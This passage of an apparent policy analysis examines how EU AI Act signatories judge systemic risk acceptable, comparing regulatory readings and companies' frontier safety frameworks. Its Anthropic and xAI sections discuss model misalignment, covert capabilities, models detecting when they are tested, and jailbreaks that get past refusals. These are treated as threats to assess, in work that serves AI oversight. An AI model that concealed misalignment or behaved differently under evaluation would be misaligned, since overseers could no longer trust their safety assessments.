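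The rule should also account for connections between risks. Two risks can rise together if they depend on the same safeguard. For example, a single technique for getting past a model's refusals could help both hackers and people trying to make a pathogen.

Some industries accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. The Code leaves little room for this, because each individual risk and the total must be acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. The answer makes little difference to signatories, because the Code does not let them proceed if any one risk is unacceptable.

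### When the risks are not acceptable

Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as to placing it on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a company must restrict or refrain from deployment if a risk is unacceptable, which is narrower than the measure's text. A company that keeps a model for its own staff also needs to find the risks acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. It may also have to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Read literally, the measure would also halt development of the model. But adding safeguards is a form of development, so the drafters presumably did not mean that all work must stop.

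In the invented example, a signatory that applies its limit to the upper estimate has to reduce that estimate from 0.064 to 0.05. It could improve its safeguards until attackers get past them in 31% of attempts instead of 40%, or release the model only to vetted customers, if that reduced the share by as much. Caputo and colleagues call this approach a risk budget. The company knows what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes, and may choose any combination that meets the limit. They contrast this with a regulator prescribing safeguards for each tier, which may be preferable while nobody can measure well how much safeguards help. If attackers can defeat every available safeguard, a very capable model may remain unacceptable however much the company spends.

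The same duties apply if the risks are acceptable now but the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. The Code does not define "soon". Suppose the signatory plans to give the model new tools in three months and expects them to raise attackers' success rate from 5% to 9%. The central estimate would then be 0.056, above the limit, so the signatory has to act before it proceeds with the current version.

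For this forward look, the signatory can use another part of its Framework, where it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. METR's template has spaces for the date by which the company thinks it has a 10% chance of having such a model, a middle date, and the date by which it thinks the chance is 90%.

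The company decides whether to proceed, and the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the decision. However, the Model Report must explain how the company reached it and whether governments, independent evaluators or other outsiders influenced it.

### How the step goes wrong

The Code lets signatories update their Frameworks, including after they have seen how a model performs, so a company that dislikes a test result can redefine the tier. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

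Some changes to a tier are legitimate, for instance when a benchmark has become too easy to be informative. The Code requires a dated changelog with reasons, so the AI Office can compare the date of a change with the dates of the tests. A signatory could make that comparison easier by reporting what the decision would have been under the old tier.

When the limit is fixed in advance, pressure to proceed can still influence the estimate. In the invented example, lowering both the number of attempts and the share that get past safeguards by a fifth would look modest, but it cuts the upper estimate from 0.064 to 0.041, which is within the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders and having different people estimate each step, so that no single assessor can steer the result.

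Other criteria just restate the decision. "We release a model if its remaining risk is appropriate" would allow any release the company wanted to make. Less obvious cases use terms such as "meaningful uplift", which Stelling and colleagues found in frameworks that did not specify how much uplift was meaningful. A tier can also be measurable but set too high to be useful. If the only tier a model has not reached is the ability to shut down the whole European grid unaided, the signatory has met the requirement to have an unreached tier but will get no warning before the model becomes dangerous.

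It is easy to mention a safety margin without saying how large it is. METR's template repeats the Code's three grounds and includes a commitment to "appropriate" margins, and METR (2025) kept that wording in a November version. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, count the lack of practical guidance on risk assessment among the main problems with AI rules worldwide, and safety margins are a good example. The Model Report must still include "details of the safety margins incorporated", so it needs something more specific than "appropriate", such as "We treat the eight-hour tier as reached at four hours" or "we apply the limit to our upper estimate".

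## What "acceptable" can mean when the law gives no number

Article 55 of the AI Act does not contain the word "acceptable". The word appears in Article 9(5), on high-risk AI systems, but neither article sets a numerical limit. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each signatory sets its own acceptance criteria and justifies them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI companies often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

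The report defines risk tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to take. That definition suits a company risking its own money, but in the invented example, most of the damage from an attack on the power grid would fall on people who had no part in the decision to release the model.

### Fields that state a number

| Field | Limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each kind of failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing |
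| British health and safety regulation | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The risk of death that an industrial activity imposes on a member of the public |
| Dutch planning near hazardous sites | 1 in a million a year | The risk of death from an accident for someone who stayed at one spot, unprotected, all year |

Koessler and colleagues trace the aviation figure to 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It applies to a single kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or roughly one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one in a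 billion per flight hour.

The British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. (Koessler and colleagues cite the same two figures from the nuclear regulator, per year of a plant's operation.) After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that the Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after public comment.

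The Dutch government started from the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the lowest of any age group at about 1 in 10,000 a year. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1% to that risk, or about 1 in a million a year. It presented the policy to parliament in 1989 and made the figure a binding limit for homes in a 2004 decree.

All three fields had data on existing risks, such as crash records and death statistics. But no data could establish that adding 1% to a child's risk of dying is acceptable. The government made that political decision in public. Systemic risks from AI lack both the data and a political decision about what is acceptable.

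Copying one of these numbers would not work well either. Suppose the invented attack killed 20 people. At the total rate of 0.064 attacks a year, such attacks would kill about 1.3 people a year among some 450 million EU residents, an annual risk of about 3 in a billion per person. This is far below a limit of one in a million, which would allow 450 deaths a year across the EU.

Limits on individual risk suit a factory with a few thousand neighbours. For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators more often set a maximum frequency for a given number of deaths. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of such an accident is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

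### Acceptable as the result of a sound process

When the law gives no number, a signatory could argue that a risk is acceptable if the company set its criteria in advance, assessed the risk competently and had the right people approve the decision. People who cannot agree on a number can often agree on a procedure, and an official can check from documents whether the company followed it. Checking the procedure may be the most practical test for harms to fundamental rights, which have no common unit.

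But a company can follow a careful procedure and still approve a terrible risk. The Code's wording also counts against this reading. A signatory must justify how its criteria "ensure" that risks are acceptable, and this requirement would be pointless if any risk that met the criteria were acceptable by definition.

A defender could reply that a sound process includes the people exposed to the risk, and that they would reject a terrible risk, but the Code does not require companies to consult them. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the criteria other fields use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals for public input through panels of different stakeholders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies on whether they consult the public or regulators about their risk tolerance, and gave one framework 0%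 on this.

In the invented example, the model raises the yearly risk of a €500 million attack from 3.9% to 6.2%. The central estimate of extra attacks is within the earlier limit of 0.05 a year, but the upper estimate is above it. Two companies could therefore both follow a sound process and reach opposite decisions about the same risk if one had committed in advance to using the central estimate and the other to using the upper one.

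### No worse than what is already on the market

European transport regulation uses a comparative rule called GAMAB, a French abbreviation that means roughly "overall at least as good". A new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule needs no absolute limit, and some errors cancel out in the comparison. If a signatory overestimates the number of attackers, for instance, the error affects its estimates for both the old model and the new one.

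A model's presence on the market does not show that the public accepts its risks. The model may be only a few months old, without the long accident record of a railway that has run for decades. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can keep growing, as described earlier. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, but they would still have to decide whether the risk at that date was acceptable.

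The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a limited version of this comparison. A signatory may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. A later model also qualifies if it has gone through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

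A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions, which the signatory must apply with a wide enough safety margin:

- the signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

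For such a model, the signatory does not have to:

- have independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk before release (Appendix 3.5);
- give independent evaluators free access to it after release (Measure 3.5);
- publish a summary of its Model Report, or of its Framework if all the company's models qualify (Measure 10.2);
- send the AI Office a routine update of the Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified (Measure 7.6).

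The concept reduces outside scrutiny, but it does not define "acceptable" as "no worse than before", because the signatory must still estimate the risk, apply its own acceptance criteria and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. However, the best models of that time are now well behind the frontier, and a new model that clearly outperforms them would not qualify. Newer reference models are a bigger concern, because the Code lets signatories disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that passes may become the reference for the next one. Twenty successive increases of 2% would compound to almost 50%.

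Whether the model in the invented example passes depends on what the risk is compared with. It fails against the 3.9% risk without the model, as any increase would. But if it replaces an older model from the same company, and the yearly risk with that older model was 6.5%, it passes because the risk with the new model is 6.2%.

### As low as reasonably practicable

This standard comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The company would therefore have to add any cheap safeguard that still helps, whereas a fixed limit gives it no reason to go further once it has met the limit.

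Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act's rules on high-risk systems this way. The text of Article 9(5) is stricter in one respect, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Article 55 contains neither standard, so applying this reading to general-purpose models relies on analogy.

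Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the standard is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A more serious problem for the most capable models is that a risk can be as low as practicable and still be far too high. The British regulator deals with this by adding an upper limit, above which a company normally cannot use the cost of reducing a risk to justify it. Teichmann similarly argues that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if its risk remains unacceptable after state-of-the-art safeguards. That test also needs an upper limit, but neither the Act nor the Code sets one.

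In the invented example, 0.024 extra attacks a year at €500 million each mean at least €12 million of expected damage a year. Suppose a better filter would halve the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, from 40% to 20%. It would prevent at least €6 million of expected damage a year and lower the total risk from 6.2% to 5.1%. If the filter costs €9 million a year, that is more than the damage it prevents but not grossly more, so the company would still have to add it, and the 6.2% risk is unacceptable. If the filter costs €200 million a year, the company would not have to add it, and the 6.2% risk is acceptable unless it exceeds an upper limit.

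### Outweighed by the benefits

People accept deaths on the roads because they value travel. By the same reasoning, a model that speeds up medical research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. Some of the AI Act's rules for AI systems follow this reasoning. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but allows them for medical or safety reasons. They interpret the Act as weighing a system's expected harm against its purpose, and then the harm that regulation would prevent against the cost of regulating.

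This is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to weigh. The benefits may also go to the company and its customers while other people bear the losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and some harms cannot be quantified. Weighing benefits also has legal limits. The Act's definition of risk includes only harm, and Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits. Gasiola and colleagues themselves say that harm to the core of a fundamental right outweighs any purpose.

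If the model in the invented example brings EU users €1 billion in gains a year, it easily passes a test that simply compares those gains with €12 million of expected damage. The version without safeguards also passes, even though it adds at least €30 million of expected damage, so the test gives the company no reason to include safeguards.

A defender of this reading can reply that the company should compare different ways of releasing the model, rather than compare release with no release. Suppose limiting the model's advanced cyber functions to vetted customers would cost users €4 million in lost gains but prevent €8 million of expected damage. Unrestricted release would then be unacceptable despite the €1 billion. This comparison uses benefits better, but the estimates of gains it requires may be as uncertain as the estimates of harm. *Open Problems* mentions a method from climate planning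 that avoids relying on a single estimate by testing each option against many plausible futures.

### Precaution when the evidence is poor

Recital (g) of the Code recognises "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The principle allows preventive action before there is proof of harm. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, such as an epidemic, because a company that delays a model can still release it later.

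The recital's only specific instruction is that signatories should consider current trends in adoption and development when identifying risks. It does not mention acceptance. A signatory could therefore argue that precaution affects which risks it examines but not how much risk it may take. However, the safety margin in Measure 4.1 serves a similar purpose to precaution, since it must account for gaps in the assessment.

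A broader objection is that precaution has no clear stopping point. Nobody can prove that a new model is harmless, and holding it back can also cause harm, for instance if defenders would have used it to find and fix weaknesses in the power grid. However, EU courts do not let public institutions act on purely hypothetical risks or demand zero risk. A precautionary restriction can also be temporary, with a specified test for lifting it.

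Before a general release, a precautionary signatory in the invented example would test how much the model helps attackers at the hardest steps. It could go ahead with the release if the result put the total risk near the bottom of the range from 4.7% to 9.9%.

### Where the readings disagree

| Reading | Is the rise from 3.9% to 6.2% acceptable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Yes, if it meets criteria set in advance | Criteria that use the upper estimate |
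| Comparative | No against 3.9%, yes against an older model at 6.5% | The choice of baseline |
| Cost-based | Not until the company adds the €9 million filter | The cost of further safeguards |
| Benefit-based | Yes, if the only alternative is no release | A safer way to release the model that keeps most of the gains |
| Precautionary | Not yet | A test of how much the model helps at the hardest steps |

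Everyone in this table uses the same estimate, so a more precise one would not settle most of the disagreement. They differ over whose losses count, what to compare the model with, and who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues note that acceptance criteria often reflect an unstated ethical viewpoint.

A signatory could combine several of these readings. It might delay release while an important test is missing, reject any risk above a fixed limit, add every safeguard for risks below that limit whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and use benefits to choose between the remaining options. This combination would be easier to defend than any single reading, but someone would still have to set the limit.

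### Who may set the limit

EU courts considered who decides what risk is unacceptable in two cases about antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned several of these additives because resistant bacteria might spread to humans. Pfizer and Alpharma, which each made one of the additives, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The court held that public institutions were responsible for determining the level of risk that society should not accept. It also held in *Pfizer* that scientific advisers' expertise was not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority, because the advisers had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility.

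These judgments support the EU institutions' power to set a limit for AI. They do not directly settle whether lawmakers may let a company choose the limit, because in both cases a public body had made the decision.

Carey argues that the Act leaves key decisions about systemic risk to private companies, and that it gives the appearance of regulatory action while the existence and scope of the risks remain unresolved. This complaint can also be made as a constitutional argument, based on older cases. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's top court ruled that a public authority could delegate clearly defined powers to private bodies if courts could review their use against objective criteria, but could not delegate wide discretion to balance conflicting goals. In a 2012 case on border guards' powers to stop ships and detain people, the court held that the EU legislature had to be involved in making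 rules that seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

Critics apply the same reasoning to systemic risk. They argue that lawmakers cannot hand companies the decision about how much risk is acceptable, because balancing safety, innovation and rights without an objective standard is a political choice.

The main defence is that companies make only the first decision. The Commission supervises them, can order them to change or withdraw a model, and need not accept a company's view of what is acceptable. Manufacturers of many other products also assess the risks of their own products under EU law. Critics reply that the Commission usually acts after the company has made its decision, using information that comes largely from the company. They add that the Commission is part of the executive, so its final say does not answer the objection that only the legislature may make such choices.

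No EU court has yet ruled on whether this case law limits risk management by companies. The argument that it does seems stronger for harmful manipulation than for cyber attacks. Most people agree that an attack on the power grid causing €500 million in damage is harmful, even if they disagree about how much risk to accept. But people often disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulation, and safeguards against manipulation may restrict what people can lawfully read or write.

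### Proposals for a public number

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities instead of by probability and severity. Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators also explore numerical limits, because regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. A limit set by regulators would reflect harm to society rather than to the company, and leave companies free to choose the safeguards that meet it.

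Levy and Perl would go further and require a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure before anyone tests a system. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects a judgement about how many accidents society will tolerate for the sake of mobility. In their example, a car's automatic braking system may fail at most once in a billion hours, and the regulator divides this allowance among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to expected harm. It also proposes continual monitoring, because the risk changes with use. But dividing a budget among causes or components does not determine how large the total should be.

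Critics can object that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to apply such a limit. In the invented example, the estimate of added risk varies eightfold with one uncertain input. Testing alone cannot establish that a system meets a very low limit. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion trials, a company would need about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. Random trials would also not represent attackers who search for weaknesses. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions rather than determine them. Exceeding a limit could, for example, trigger further tests or a notice to the regulator instead of an automatic ban.

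A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and even a strict limit offers little protection if the risk analysis is wrong. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly to a fault in the flight-control system involved. It therefore rated such a fault as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic faults did not apply. A public limit for AI would need independent checks of the assumptions behind the estimates as well as the arithmetic.

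Finally, a limit for each model does not limit the total. If ten companies each added 0.05 attacks a year, the combined increase would be 0.5, or one extra attack every two years. The true figure might be lower, since attackers could use one model in place of another, but a regulator could not rely on that. A limit for the whole industry would avoid the problem, but someone would have to divide it among competitors, including companies that have not yet entered the market.

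These objections are stronger against a single binding number for all systemic risks than against a provisional limit for one well-defined harm. The AI Office could start with cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that cause damage above a stated cost, because the data and methods for these are comparatively good. It could publish its reasons for the limit, invite comments as the British regulator did, and at first use the limit to decide which models need closer review.

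## What providers have published

The AI Office receives a signatory's acceptance criteria and risk estimates in full, but the public may see only a summary, or nothing. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The measure does not specify who decides whether and how much publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the initial decision.

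The signatory may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The published version of a Model Report must still include "high-level descriptions" of the results of the risk assessment. These results include the risk estimate, but a signatory could describe it in general terms without giving a probability or a severity. The signatory also does not have to publish its reasons for choosing a method, though under Measure 10.1 it must keep them on file in case the AI Office asks for them.

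Much of what providers have published exists for reasons other than the Code. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish how they would handle severe risks, and the total has since grown to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve with a published policy by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, and Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply.

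A gap in a public document may not exist in the version the AI Office holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, leaves legal duties that go beyond it to separate documents. The policy is still a reasonable guide to Anthropic's approach, since the company has said that the Frameworks the Code requires build on it.

### The frameworks side by side

*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a table by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, compares eight developers against Measure 4.1 of the Code. It lists frameworks for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's twelve companies include Microsoft and Amazon but not Mistral, although Mistral has signed the Code.

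The table below gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026. The other entries describe versions from 2025, which the companies may have since replaced. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Company, framework and date | Main risks covered | Probability and severity | What triggers a tier | When the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Both in words, in separate Risk Reports | Capability or use, mostly described in words | Anthropic judges that the benefits justify it |
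| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Severity in numbers: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No probability | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | "Expected harm at severe scale", without figures | "Critical capability levels", described in words | A governance body finds the case for safety adequate |
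| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; autonomy | Ratings in words, no probability | Capability rated from low to critical | The rating after safeguards is low or medium |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; automated AI research | Severity in words, no probability | "Critical capability thresholds", described in words | Amazon judges the safeguards appropriate |
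| xAI, Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Neither in its numerical thresholds | Scores on tests | The scores stay below set limits |
| Mistral | Not on METR's list in December 2025 | – | – | – |

None of these frameworks gives a numerical probability of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is the most specific about severity, but it only sets a minimum severity for harms to count and does not estimate how bad the harm from a particular model would be. Google's phrase is close to the AI Act's definition of risk, because expected harm combines probability with severity, but Google does not make clear how much expected harm it would accept.

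Capability thresholds were in use before the Code. METR found in August 2024 that every policy it had studied used them. Signatories could keep using them under the Code, but they also had to estimate harm.

### Anthropic: an argument that ends in a word

Under its policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. In each report, it will analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, which is the risk left after safeguards. It will then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

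The reports cover only the worst outcomes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The hypothetical €500 million attack would be far too small to count. The policy has no threshold for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, two of the Code's four compulsory risks, so Anthropic has to estimate those risks elsewhere.

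Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the risk of misalignment (an AI model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) into eight claims. The main ones are:

- models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities;
- the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is "low", as is the expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts;
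- unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely";
- safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the known and context-dependent kinds, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for the pervasive kind.

Each claim depends on others. Anthropic gives four separate grounds for its estimate of "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

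A conclusion can be stronger than any one of its grounds if the grounds are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance of such misalignment, and each of the other three grounds halves the odds. The chance then falls to about 3%, but it stays at 20% if a single flaw undermines all three. The model's ability to detect when someone is testing it could be such a flaw, at least for the grounds that depend on observed behaviour. Anthropic lists underestimating this ability among the limitations of its assessment.

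Probability words also make it hard to combine the claims. In another invented illustration, if "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of pervasive misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards contain it, the chance of misalignment that safeguards don't contain is 2%. If the words mean 1% and 80%, which is also a fair reading, that chance is 0.2%, ten times lower.

The argument is still much more useful than the rating alone, because a critic can challenge a particular step. METR did this with Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

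Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, how it framed its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. This is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still be very low. METR also had access to non-public material.

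### How the rating changed

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. This rating doesn't show how much higher the risk is.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had become less certain of the "very low" rating, but it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" that rating, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

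Outsiders could easily mistake that loss of confidence for a measured increase in danger. Anthropic could have avoided this by stating its confidence separately from its risk estimate, for instance as "very low, with less confidence than in April".

Small edits matter too when the whole estimate is one or two words. In one copy of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". A later copy has "very low" in the same sentence. This is probably a correction, since the rating before those models was "very low", but a reader of the first copy would have thought the risk had gone up.

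Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again attributed the rating to increased uncertainty after the incidents. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment section of the new system card as a "delta", meaning it covers changes since the previous assessment, so readers also need the August report to follow the argument.

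### How Anthropic decides that the risk is acceptable

Anthropic's policy does not name a rating at which the company must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, called Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

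Anthropic's strictest procedure applies when it relies on a marginal risk argument, which says that its own models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and uses this argument to go ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of proceeding. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

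Earlier versions of the policy were closer to the Code. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version specified safeguards to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

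That may be a sound argument about what is best for the world, but it fits poorly with Measure 4.2, which has no exception for a company whose competitors are more reckless. The argument also relies on benefits, which Measure 4.1 doesn't mention. A signatory that reasoned this way in its public policy would need a different justification in its Model Report.

### xAI: a score on a test

xAI's framework of August 2025 takes almost the opposite approach. For malicious use, its criterion for releasing a model was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. For loss of control, it was that the model be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

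These criteria are useful because xAI fixed them in advance and because, unlike a rating such as "low", they can be checked by anyone with the same test and the same version of the model.

Neither figure is a probability of harm. A MASK score of 49% clearly does not mean a 49% chance of losing control of the model. The limit for restricted queries, "fewer than 1 in 20", is a share of test questions, though it is easier to mistake for a 5% risk. That share depends on which questions the testers chose and how hard they tried to get an answer.

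Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries and so passes. If each rewording of a question had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 versions would have an 87% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer may be useless to someone who lacks the skill or materials to act on it. The risk could therefore be much higher or lower than the score suggests.

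The invented cyber attack shows how using a test score directly as an input to the risk model can distort the estimate. The earlier estimate of 0.024 extra attacks a year assumed that attackers get past the safeguards in 40% of attempts. Replacing 40% with a test score of 4% would cut the estimate to 0.0024, even though neither the attackers nor the model had changed. To use the score properly, the signatory would have to estimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds against a model with that score.

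The score also does not measure severity. A model that answers one question in 25 might reveal a minor detail or the hardest step in making a pathogen, and its score would be the same either way. xAI could still use the limit in a tier, but it would need a separate estimate to satisfy Measure 3.4.

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Simula says these practices are common across the industry.

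### METR's example framework

METR's template shows how a company might write a Framework around the Code's measures, but it covers estimation only briefly. The hypothetical company develops risk scenarios, combines them with evaluation results, incident reports and other information, and estimates probability and severity with "state-of-the-art methods". This description closely follows Measure 3.4, and METR does not pick a method or work through an estimate.

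The sample scenarios specify severity in more detail than probability. In one, an AI system finds weaknesses in power grid networks and times attacks on several substations, causing outages of more than a week in major population centres and "$X billion" in damage. The company fills in the amount. The scenario has no blank for the attack's probability, although a company could easily add one.

The tiers contain more numbers. A model reaches the tier for AI research if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. The tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to attacks that kill more than 100 people, but a company would apply it by comparing the model's benchmark results with those of models that may already have reached the tier. METR itself warns that benchmark scores don't map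 clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm.

One suggested safeguard for that tier is to verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject. This measures how hard the testers searched. If they find nothing, a company would still need to judge how likely determined attackers are to succeed.

The November 2025 revision of METR's template has a key showing which text derives from the Code, which from the Californian law, and which METR added. In the revision, METR states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's account, a signatory that only filled in the blanks would fall short. The template is more useful as a checklist of the subjects a Framework must cover.

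### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

In the most detailed comparison, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies defined a quantitative risk tolerance.

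The scores are low partly because of the standard chosen. A framework loses marks for lacking a numerical tolerance, which the Code doesn't require, so the 35% figure doesn't measure compliance with the Code. The 52% figure is more informative because it shows that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but would still fall short of the standards of older industries.

The Future of Life Institute used the Code itself as the standard. In addition to its table on Measure 4.1, its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers which risks the companies look for, and its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers how they decide whether to proceed. However, the institute paraphrases Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds "for acceptable systemic risk". The measure itself requires less, since a tier can be measurable without stating how much risk is acceptable. A framework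 could therefore satisfy the measure and still do badly against the paraphrase.

Both comparisons also grade what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do better or worse than it promised when it estimates risks. METR's review of the February Risk Report is a better test of estimation in practice, but it covers only one section of one company's report.

### Why companies avoid numbers

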